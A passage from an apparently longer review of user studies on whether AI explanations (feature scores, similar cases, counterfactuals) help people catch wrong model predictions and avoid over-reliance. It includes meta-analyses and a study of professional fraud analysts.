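The 2023 study by Chen and colleagues used tables and text, with LIME feature scores instead of heat maps. Half of its 26 participants judged whether people in United States census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. The models were random forests that were about 81% accurate on incomes and 75% on professions.

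Participants first judged 16 cases without the model's predictions. They later judged the same cases in a different order with the predictions, thinking aloud as they decided. For eight cases, they also saw LIME scores, shown as signed bars for incomes and as coloured words for biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true label. The researchers included extra cases that the model got wrong, so it was right on only 62.5% of them overall.

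The counts that the researchers publish allow a comparison of the same people's answers before and after they saw the model:

| Task and explanation | Model right: alone, then with the model | Model wrong: alone, then with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, feature scores | 74%, then 86% | 36%, then 18% |
| Incomes, similar cases | 72%, then 91% | 46%, then 38% |
| Professions, feature scores | 72%, then 89% | 44%, then 23% |
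| Professions, similar cases | 63%, then 85% | 51%, then 49% |

Feature scores and similar cases both raised people's accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy roughly halved with feature scores (p = .09 for incomes and p < .01 for professions) and changed little with similar cases. Overall, people with similar cases were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, which was better than people alone and better than the model. People with feature scores were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on professions.

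No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself could have caused part of the fall with feature scores. The comparison between the two explanations is more reliable, but it uses only 39 decisions per cell for the wrong predictions, and participants started from a higher level on the cases they later saw with neighbours. Most participants also had a lot of machine-learning experience, and speaking aloud probably made them pay more attention than usual.

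### How people came to overrule the model

From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition, meaning beliefs or rules of thumb that people bring to a decision:

- Intuition about the outcome is a belief about the right answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- Intuition about features is a belief about which facts matter and how much. A participant might think that the model gives age too little weight, or that an associate's degree matters less at 50 than at 25.
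- Intuition about the model's limits is a sense that this prediction may be unreliable, for example because the model was wrong about similar people.

With each kind of explanation, people can find reasons to overrule the model. They may strongly disagree with its answer, find something in the explanation that discredits the prediction, or notice a sign that the model is unreliable for that case. None of these reasons guarantees a better decision. A few people rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature.

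Feature scores seemed to weaken people's own view of the answer. The biography text itself was coloured, and some participants scanned the colours instead of reading it. Others worked through the bars for features they would otherwise have ignored. In eight income decisions, people who had answered correctly on their own switched to the model's wrong answer after seeing feature scores. In five of these, they said they had little intuition about the case and deferred to the model. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after considering only some of the features. On biographies, people abandoned a right answer ten times. In four of these, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words were meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

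Similar cases made the original description easier to read on its own, and they also taught people about the task. One participant correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that both similar cases were professors and that all three biographies mentioned sophisticated art venues. A list of influential words can't provide this evidence because it doesn't include anyone else's true profession.

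### A warning that people noticed

The clearest advantage of the examples came from cases where the model had been wrong about both neighbours. Adding up the published counts for the two tasks shows how informative this was:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Model wrong about the present case | Participant right, when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 33 (26%) | 9 of 33 |
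| One right, one wrong | 59 | 22 (37%) | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 23 (100%) | 20 of 23 |

In all 23 decisions where the model had misjudged both neighbours, it was also wrong about the present case, and participants nearly always gave the right answer. When the model made other errors, participants were right in only 14 of 55 decisions (25%), not much better than the 16 of 78 (21%) with feature scores. Most of the advantage of similar cases in exposing errors therefore came from the decisions with two misjudged neighbours. These were fewer than a third of the wrong predictions, and 23 decisions are too few to establish that two misjudged neighbours are always such a reliable sign of error.

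When the model had mispredicted just one of the two nearest cases, it was wrong 37% of the time, the same as its error rate across the experiment. One mispredicted neighbour was therefore almost no help in spotting errors. The 25-year-old defendant's two nearest cases are B, which the model got wrong, and A, which it got right. On this evidence, a judge should be wary of overruling the prediction because of B alone.

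The feature scores could also signal errors. Chen and colleagues marked the cases where positive and negative scores nearly balanced, using the lowest quarter of differences as the cut-off. The model was wrong in 41 of 64 such decisions (64%), compared with 37 of 144 others (26%). This signal appeared in more of the errors than mispredicted neighbours did. But only a few participants remarked on it, and they did hardly any better on wrong predictions with it (9 of 41 right) than without it (7 of 37). To notice it, they would have had to add up the bars or shades of colour mentally, while two wrong predictions next to two true labels were easy to see.

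### Examples that can contradict the model

People can see this warning only if the rule for selecting neighbours allows mispredicted ones to appear. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin's 2021 experiments showed only neighbours that the model had predicted correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from the other. The lack of mispredicted neighbours may be why feature contributions compared so well with examples there. The neighbours in Cau and Spano's loan study couldn't give this warning either, because they were shown without their true outcomes.

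For tables and text, the display needs to show each neighbour's true and predicted labels, and the program must not filter out awkward cases. The model's errors also have to cluster, so that the model is more likely to be wrong about a person if it was wrong about similar people. If the errors were scattered at random, the neighbours would reveal nothing about whether a prediction is wrong. Developers can check for clustering by counting how often the model is wrong when it was also wrong about the neighbours.

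With photographs, people can also compare the images themselves, but only if the classes look different enough. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses similar-looking classes by showing neighbours from several of them. It cites an earlier study in which people who saw examples from the predicted class accepted 81.5% of a model's wrong bird identifications. In the paper's own experiment with 60 participants, one group saw five photographs of the predicted species, and another saw one photograph of each of the model's five most likely species. The first group correctly accepted or rejected the label 54.55% of the time and the second 64.58%, and the researchers report less over-reliance in the second. A person who sees a tern beside five kinds of tern can look for the best match, rather than only judge whether the predicted species is close enough.

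They also trained a second network to compare each photograph with neighbours from the ten most likely species, and used its scores to adjust the first network's ranking. This raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%. The extra training may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that comparisons across species can reveal errors the original classifier missed. The method only works if the right species is among the candidates. It was in the classifier's top ten for 98.63% of the bird photographs, but people saw only five species, and if all five are wrong, a person looking for the best match will still find one among them.

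## Do counterfactuals reduce over-reliance?

Neighbours from several classes make people consider other answers, and a counterfactual might do the same for a case described in numbers. Lee and Chew (2023) make this argument in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. People often accept a prediction by rule of thumb, and a list of influential features mostly gives them reasons to agree with it. A counterfactual shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, so people may look at the case more critically. Lee and Chew compare this to "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept advice, such as a delay before the prediction appears.

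More thinking helps only if the explanation contains something that reveals the error. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on wrong predictions when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. Only 15 people saw the most revealing explanations, in a small exploratory study. Counterfactuals are occasionally this revealing. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower risk score for having more juvenile charges, and concluded that it was "off base". But most counterfactuals, like those for cases A and B, look reasonable whether the prediction is right or wrong.

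Earlier experiments don't settle whether counterfactuals reduce over-reliance. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviewed user studies and found mixed support for counterfactuals in general. Wang and Yin reported no clear improvement in trust calibration, and the accuracy gain in Cau and Spano's loan study was uncertain.

### Therapists and students judging stroke patients

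Lee and Chew tested their argument on seven therapists, who had almost 13 years of experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. The participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how fully each patient could make the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning back. They answered alone, then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and gave a final answer.

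Everyone made eight decisions with each of two displays. One was a chart of the three features with the highest SHAP scores, comparing the patient's affected side with the unaffected side. The other added written counterfactuals from DiCE, such as the two joint measurements that would have to be lower for the network to change its score from full to limited movement. The experiment tests the effect of adding counterfactuals to feature scores, but it has no prediction-only control, so it can't show whether either display is better than the network's score alone.

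The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is actually the fall in wrong final decisions of every kind, 29 out of 136. It combines a larger fall in over-reliance with a rise in under-reliance. The network was wrong in five of the eight cases for each display, so the published counts can be separated:

| Change when the display included counterfactuals | Therapists | Students | All |
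|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 | 39 fewer of 85 |
| Right outputs rejected | 6 more of 21 | 4 more of 30 | 10 more of 51 |
| Wrong final decisions | 5 fewer of 56 | 24 fewer of 80 | 29 fewer of 136 |

By the definition used here, over-reliance fell by 46 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 20. If those changes held, adding counterfactuals would lower people's overall accuracy with any model that is right more than about 70% of the time. The network was right in only 37.5% of the test cases because the researchers chose to include many of its errors. Its results on the full set of videos suggest that it would normally be right much more often.

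The counts are also hard to reconcile with the study's other main result. Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. When the network was wrong, its advice lowered people's F1 scores below what they had achieved alone:

| Loss in F1 score after seeing a wrong output | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Feature scores and counterfactuals | 2.8 | 14.0 |

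Counterfactuals reduced the students' loss by only 4 points, although the students accepted 56 percentage points fewer wrong outputs, possibly because their first answers were already much more accurate in the cases they saw with counterfactuals. If so, the counterfactuals can't explain most of the drop in accepted wrong outputs. But Lee and Chew balanced the order of the tasks, which should have made such a gap unlikely, and F1 scores don't translate directly into percentages of correct answers. The smaller estimate, about 4 to 6 points, is still safer to rely on. Even with counterfactuals, both groups did worse on these cases than they had alone.

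Decisions took 75 seconds on average with counterfactuals and 57 without. More careful analysis could explain the extra time, but participants also had more text to read. They rated their trust in the system at about 74 out of 100 with feature scores and 45 with counterfactuals. The lower rating is closer to the network's 37.5% accuracy in the test, which Lee and Chew take as a sign of better calibration. However, participants found the counterfactual display more frustrating and less useful, and a confusing display could lower trust in an accurate model too.

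The study had 17 participants, so it justifies a larger experiment but is not good evidence that counterfactuals reduce over-reliance. The therapists' final decisions improved by only 5 out of 56, which was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level.

### Six displays for one risk score

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2023, and included the control that Lee and Chew lacked. Each of the 559 online participants rated 30 real defendants from 0 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime before trial. The model, a gradient-boosted classifier that combines many small decision trees, used six features, including age and prior convictions. Participants also saw each defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use.

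One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw the model's score. The other four groups saw the profile, the score and an explanation:

- Complete contributions listed the features that raised the score and those that lowered it, ordered by SHAP value.
- Selective contributions named only the most influential feature in each direction.
- Diverse counterfactuals were three DiCE examples that could change any of the six features.
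- Selective counterfactuals were three DiCE examples that could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

Like Green and Chen, the researchers scored each answer as one minus the Brier score, which is the squared error. If a participant puts the 25-year-old's risk at 6 out of 10 and the defendant reoffends, the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so the answer scores 0.84. If the defendant doesn't reoffend, it scores 0.64.

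They also calculated each display's gain, which is the share of the gap between unaided people and the model that the display closed:

gain = (group's score − unaided people's score) ÷ (model's score − unaided people's score)

The model's average score was 0.80, and the published gains imply about 0.71 for people who didn't see it.

| Display | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
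| Complete contributions | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective contributions | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All five groups did better than unaided people and worse than the model. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with the model's score alone.

The analysis most relevant to over-reliance covers only the defendants the model misclassified, either as high risk or as low or medium risk. Diverse counterfactuals were the only explanation that significantly improved people's estimates for these defendants, compared with the score alone (p < .05). This is better evidence than Lee and Chew's because the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. But the paper doesn't give the size of the effect, and with four explanations tested, one result just below .05 could easily be due to chance.

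The diverse-counterfactual group also had a slightly lower average score across all defendants than the group that saw the score alone. If it did better when the model was wrong, it probably did worse when the model was right. Lee and Chew's counts show the same trade-off. People would also produce this pattern if they gave the model less weight without being better at recognising its errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the weight people gave the model with Green and Chen's influence measure, which divides how far a person moves toward the model's estimate by how far from it they started. Participants for whom the model happened to be more accurate gave it more weight. This was true in every group that saw the score, so people didn't need an explanation to do this.

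To test reliability further, the researchers checked whether people could judge their own performance and the model's. In every group, participants' confidence was unrelated to how well they did. Only people who saw diverse counterfactuals rated the model's accuracy in line with the accuracy they had experienced, and only people who saw complete contributions rated its fairness in line with the fairness they had experienced. The researchers measured fairness as the difference in how often the model wrongly predicted high risk for Black and white defendants. Because each of these two successes occurred in only one of five groups, they are weak evidence that diverse counterfactuals help people judge accuracy and complete contributions help them judge fairness.

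No explanation reduced the racial difference in participants' own false alarms compared with showing the score alone, and no group gave the model less weight when it was less fair. In every group, participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. This difference was smallest with the score alone (0.15) and largest with diverse counterfactuals (0.59). One participant said they assumed the algorithm was racist and so lowered its scores for Black defendants. Such a rule can correct some errors, but it isn't based on the explanation.

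Some participants did use the counterfactuals. One lowered their estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. Others ignored them because the examples had extreme ages, strange crimes or very many convictions. The researchers had generated the examples at random for variety, so a method that produced examples more similar to the defendant might have worked better.

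### Judges and the actual defendant

Lay participants paid a little to estimate risk may be willing to think about an imaginary defendant, but judges may not. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting judges from two American states to think aloud about invented cases based on real court records. All worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that turns a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record into risk scores. A table converts the scores into a recommendation, ranging from release without conditions to detention.

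The judges first decided each case with the recommendation alone. They then saw a list of single changes to the defendant's profile, such as one fewer missed court date, that would make the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision.

At first, all eight mistook the counterfactuals for facts. Some thought the defendant's record had been updated, and they couldn't understand how it could point in both directions. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, one judge wanted to know what the charge was. In a real court, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction that doesn't exist.

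After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how a judge might use them. For example, if a slightly older defendant would get a more lenient recommendation, a judge who considers age unimportant could adjust for that. The next four judges could summarise the idea correctly, but they responded to the cases in much the same way as the first four. Once the judges in both rounds understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them because they had to decide about the actual defendant.

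When someone mistakes an imaginary conviction for a real one, the explanation has failed, or at least its display has. Yacoby and colleagues tried only one layout. A clearer one might prevent the mistake, for instance by keeping the real record on the screen and labelling each change as a test of the tool.

Setting the counterfactuals aside is easier to defend. Knowing that the invented model would have predicted no further offence for a 32-year-old doesn't help anyone judge whether the 25-year-old will reoffend. Yacoby and colleagues point out that judges routinely use counterfactuals, for example when they ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. Those questions concern what the defendant did in the case before the court, whereas the study's counterfactuals changed a criminal record that the defendant could no longer alter, to show how the tool works.

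The judges generally overlooked that a counterfactual can show when a recommendation depends heavily on a single fact, which is a reason to check that fact or give the recommendation less weight. One judge did see this use, and would question the tool if one factor moved the recommendation several steps. This judge would also consider discounting old missed court dates for a defendant who had since completed treatment, once the lawyers had supplied the details. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that letting judges change a specific fact and see the new recommendation would suit this kind of reasoning better than giving them a ready-made list.

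On balance, the evidence suggests that the explanation suited the task poorly and that a confusing display made this worse. The study can't show whether counterfactuals reduce over-reliance, because the cases were invented and have no true outcomes against which to check a recommendation. It does show that an experienced decision-maker may have a principled reason not to use counterfactuals, and that over-reliance can have causes that no explanation would address. One judge deferred to the recommendations after getting the impression at a training course that the organisers wanted judges to follow them.

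### Asking why the model is unsure

A counterfactual can explain the model's confidence instead of its prediction. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, look for a changed version of the case that gets the same prediction but clearly higher or lower confidence. They define confidence as the difference between the two highest class probabilities, which for the 25-year-old is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

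If U(c) is the model's confidence in the changed case c, and T is a threshold chosen by the user, the program minimises:

dist(c, x) + |U(c) − T|

It accepts only cases that have the same predicted class as the original but fall on the other side of the threshold. Suppose a judge asks why the model isn't at least 50% confident that the 25-year-old will reoffend. One answer is that the defendant has only 2 priors. With 5, the log-odds would be 1.15, the probability 0.76 and the confidence 0.52. A judge who suspects that the record is incomplete could then check it before relying on the prediction.

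Le and colleagues tested two explanation formats on 180 online participants. Half worked with a logistic model that predicted people's incomes, and half with one that predicted whether employees would leave their company. One group saw counterfactual examples in a table, another saw a graph of how the model's confidence changes with one feature, and the control group saw no explanation. Participants then chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. Both formats improved scores and self-reported trust compared with no explanation (p < .005).

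This result concerns uncertainty awareness, and the control group was a weak comparison because it saw only the people's details and the predicted class, which gave it almost no basis for inferring confidence. Scores for the two formats did not differ significantly, but participants' comments revealed different weaknesses. People who saw examples often looked for the closest one and missed the trend. One person picked the employee whose daily pay was nearest to that in the highest-confidence example, although confidence rose as pay fell. People who saw graphs were reluctant to extend a trend beyond the values shown.

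The study did not measure over-reliance, because participants didn't use the model to make their own decisions. Whether these explanations could reduce over-reliance depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. In Cau and Spano's loan study, the model was wrong on half of its high-confidence test cases, and people followed most of those errors. A convincing explanation of the model's high confidence could have led people to follow even more of them.

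### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies bear on the question, but none of them directly measures whether counterfactuals make people accept fewer wrong predictions.

In the house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, people who had seen counterfactuals with ranges chose the AI more often. Lee and Chew's argument suggests that people would scrutinize the AI more rather than delegate to it more, but the experiment can't show whether the extra delegation was over-reliance.

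*Show Me How* (2025) combined counterfactuals with a chatbot based on a large language model, for novices. It did not measure over-reliance directly, but the novices' conversations and their limited awareness of the chatbot's weaknesses suggested that they trusted it too readily. Users who knew about those weaknesses were more cautious. A chatbot could help with the judges' confusion by letting them ask whether a change was real. However, it may explain the counterfactual incorrectly, and the paper recommends warning users about this.

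The most direct measurements come from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tested counter-explanations. These are reasons the AI's answer to the present case might be wrong, whereas counterfactuals describe a different case. When the system showed counter-explanations only while users' trust was high, over-reliance at those moments fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8–20%, depending on the task.

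When the system always showed counter-explanations, they helped less, and in one task people with high trust did worse than with no intervention. The paper suggests that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they are always present. The same could happen to counterfactuals in everyday use. Lee and Chew's participants saw them in only eight decisions, far fewer than a therapist would make in a few weeks with such a system.

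## Does any of them beat the prediction alone?

None of the four explanations in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment made people more accurate than the model's score alone did. A single experiment can easily miss a small benefit, so researchers have also pooled results from many experiments in meta-analyses.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines experiments on different tasks by putting their results on a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In these experiments the standard deviation is often around ten percentage points of accuracy, so a standardised difference of 0.5 would be about five points.

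Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine suitable articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 27. Both covered classification tasks in which different groups of people saw different displays. The brackets give 95% intervals:

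| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Comparisons and participants | 33 and 5,083 | 38 and about 4,589 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Comparisons and participants | 11 and 999 | 68 and 7,706 |

Showing people a prediction with an explanation therefore raises their accuracy by about five percentage points, of which the explanation contributes about one. Haag's effect size of 0.09 is statistically significant but small. A random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person who saw only the AI's advice about 52.5% of the time.

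Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear assignment to groups or excluding participants after the experiment had begun. The average benefit over AI alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .06).

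Haag also compared types of explanation, again with AI alone as the control:

| Type | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the types of explanation were not significant (p = .49). Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but the intervals are too wide to support that. Counterfactuals could be somewhat better than feature scores or clearly worse. The categories are also broad. The feature-score category includes global importance, individual contributions and heat maps, and the counterfactual category also includes Anchors rules.

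Both meta-analyses measure only accuracy, which can hide changes in over-reliance, as in the comparison of Mara and Jonas. They also exclude experiments in which each participant saw several displays, such as Lee and Chew's, because people may carry over what they learn from one display to the next. Some of Haag's control groups saw only a prediction, while others also saw the model's confidence.

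Schemmer and colleagues found that AI with explanations, compared with no AI, helped people much more with text (0.72) than with tables (0.01). But seven of the eight comparisons using tables were about defendants, and the eighth, about incomes, showed a large benefit (0.78). The difference may be due more to how hard crime is to predict than to the use of tables.

### Confidence figures and rules

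Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave explanations a harder test by comparing them with the model's confidence. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some explanations highlighted influential words chosen by LIME, and others came from human experts. These are the average scores that Schemmer and colleagues list:

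| Display | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82.0% | 87.5% | 58.0% |
| Prediction and confidence | 89.0% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Explanations, lowest to highest group | 87.5% to 89.5% | 91.0% to 92.0% | 68.0% to 70.0% |

People who saw explanations achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better with the model than either people or the model did alone. But people who saw only a confidence figure with each prediction scored about as well, so the explanations were probably not the reason. The explanations also made people more likely to accept a prediction, whether it was right or wrong.

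In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used a control group that saw the prediction without a confidence figure. They assigned 300 online workers to six groups of 50. Three groups predicted incomes and three predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw a prediction, and one saw a prediction and an Anchors rule. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

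On incomes, where the model was right about 84% of the time, people's average accuracy was 64% without AI, 70% with the prediction and 73% with both the prediction and the rule. The prediction helped significantly, but the rule's additional three points could be due to chance (p = .28). On defendants, where the model was right about 69% of the time, the averages were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0% in the same order, with no significant differences. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The rules did not significantly change that ability.

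Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model. Ten of those 14 were predicting reoffending without an explanation, and three were predicting it with an explanation.

### Professional fraud analysts

Online workers judging incomes may know little about the subject and have little at stake. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues studied three professional analysts who check purchases for a large online merchant (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2024). The merchant's random forest gives each purchase a fraud score. The system automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high scores, and the analysts review most of the rest.

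In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant rise in accuracy to explanations. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. The new experiment used the real fraud rate of 15%, and analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

With so little fraud, accuracy is a poor measure. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition. The researchers therefore measured money:

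regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue available from perfect decisions

Wrongly blocking a $100 purchase counts as an $80 loss, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. Approving a $100 fraud counts as a $300 loss. If fraudulent and honest purchases had the same average value, approving everything would produce a regret of about 13%.

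The analysts judged 500 purchases under each condition. Two conditions used placebo explanations, which highlighted either randomly chosen features or useless details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase:

| Display | Regret | Frauds caught | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| With SHAP contributions | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67 s |
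| With TreeInterpreter contributions | 10.0% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| With LIME scores | 11.6% | 38.7% | 58 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| With useless details | 9.7% | 29.9% | 62 s |

The fraud score made the analysts faster without significantly reducing regret. None of the real explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of frauds caught compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for computing contributions in tree models, made the analysts significantly slower. The real explanations did no better than the placebos on regret, but they made the analysts more confident.

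The times include ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts made slightly more of these referrals with SHAP, though the difference was not significant, and this accounts for about six of SHAP's 16 extra seconds. The rest come from slower decisions. Some of the delay might disappear with practice. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to skip explanations as the experiment went on.

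Each condition included only about 75 frauds, so a fall in detection from 49% to 39% is about eight frauds, and the experiment could have missed a real change of that size. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that contributions will help experts judge real cases. It did not test counterfactuals or similar cases. In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. A display of similar purchases could provide that context.

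### Why the benefit is so small

One likely reason is that many explanations contain no new information about whether the prediction is right. Contributions and counterfactuals come from the model and the case, so they can't include a fact about the 25-year-old that the model lacked. If the screen already shows a 60% probability, contributions of +0.60, −0.25 and −0.18 only break it down. They help if the reader knows something the model lacked, such as that one of the priors belongs to somebody else. Similar cases with their true outcomes can add evidence, as the misjudged neighbours did in Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study.

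The placebo results in the fraud study fit this account, because if the content of real contributions helps, they should do better than random features. But the results would look the same if the explanations contained useful information that the analysts ignored.

Some readers may also lack the knowledge to use an explanation. Many of Wang and Yin's participants, for example, probably knew too little about forests. But this can't be the whole answer, because the fraud analysts knew their subject and Alufaisan and colleagues' participants had feedback on every case.

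Checking an explanation also takes time. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If a model is right on 75% of cases and reading the explanation would let someone catch one in five of its errors, reading would improve one decision in 20. Cau and Spano paid £0.12 per correct decision, so at that rate reading each explanation would earn a participant an average of 0.6 pence, and skipping it would be sensible. A judge's mistakes do far more harm, but mostly to other people.

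There is good evidence that people often skip explanations. In Spillner and colleagues' student-dropout experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the model's advice in 44.8% of cases. They spent about half as long on it when it agreed with their first answer as when it didn't. An explanation of a wrong prediction can't help someone who made the same mistake and sees no reason to read it.

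However, longer reading was not associated with better decisions. Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those that took over 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. This suggests that making people look longer would not be enough to improve their decisions. It doesn't show that reading did harm, because people probably spent longer on harder cases.

Individual studies disagree because their samples are small. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.09. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 per group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not one this small. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) on predicting incomes, people were right 70.0% of the time with the prediction alone and 65.5% with feature contributions. But Schemmer and colleagues list only nine people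 in each of those groups, so few that chance can easily produce a gap of that size in either direction.

The results vary more than chance alone would explain. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's larger collection, five unusual results out of 68 accounted for most of the variation beyond chance, and removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. Explanations could therefore help or harm a lot in a particular setting, but most of the experiments are consistent with a very small benefit.

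### Does presentation matter more than type?

If the type of explanation makes so little difference, its format may matter more. Spillner and colleagues showed feature contributions in three formats: coloured highlighting in the table of student data, a bar chart, and a written description. They then looked at cases where the model disagreed with a participant's first answer.

Among people without AI experience, the written description multiplied the odds of switching to the model's answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, and the bar chart by about 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 21.7 for the written description. Among people with AI experience, the written description multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

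The written description persuaded people but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. People without AI experience who started with a wrong answer switched 76.7% of the time when the model was right. Those who started with the right answer switched 73.3% of the time when the model was wrong. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

The formats differed in content as well as appearance, which may explain some of the effect. Participants saw the highlighting in a first round, where the researchers had chosen the model's answers in advance and worked out plausible feature scores afterwards. The bar charts and written descriptions came from a second round, which used a real model and SHAP.

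Another way to change the presentation is to leave out the recommendation and show evidence for and against each possible answer. The weight of evidence measures how strongly a fact favours a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = ln(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose that 30% of defendants who reoffend are 25 or younger, compared with 15% of those who don't. Being 25 or younger then has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69 for reoffending and −0.69 for not reoffending. A display for the 25-year-old might list youth as evidence for reoffending, and the short record and lack of a felony charge as evidence against it. The display wouldn't show the prediction "will reoffend", so the judge would have to weigh the evidence.

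Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of display in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model than people who saw a recommendation, though under-reliance rose slightly. The evidence resembles a set of signed contributions, so the result supports the idea that presentation matters. But the display also withholds the model's answer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from seeing both sides and how much from having no recommendation to copy. The rise in under-reliance would also do more harm with a more accurate model.

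### Measuring the information before a study

An experiment on people can't easily show whether an explanation failed because it contained nothing useful or because people didn't use it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a way to check the content first. They train a second machine-learning model, called an agent, on the information that participants would see:

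1. Generate many examples of the task. In forward simulation, each example contains a case and its explanation, and the correct answer is the original model's prediction.
2. Train the agent to give the correct answer from that information.
3. Test the agent on new examples. Its accuracy measures how much usable information the display contains.

Researchers repeat this for each candidate explanation, then run the human study with only the promising ones. The method, called SimEvals, covers three tasks: predicting the model's output (forward simulation), predicting whether that output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faults in the training data, such as missing values filled in with the average. When the agents were clearly more accurate with one explanation than with another, people's accuracy differed in a similar way.

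The method could be adapted to test whether explanations help with spotting wrong predictions, which none of the three tasks involves. One agent would receive the case, the prediction and the confidence, and another would also receive the explanation. Both would learn to classify the prediction as right or wrong. If the second agent did no better than the first, the explanation would probably contain no extra information about correctness, at least none that such an agent could find. A person could still benefit by combining the explanation with knowledge the agents didn't have.

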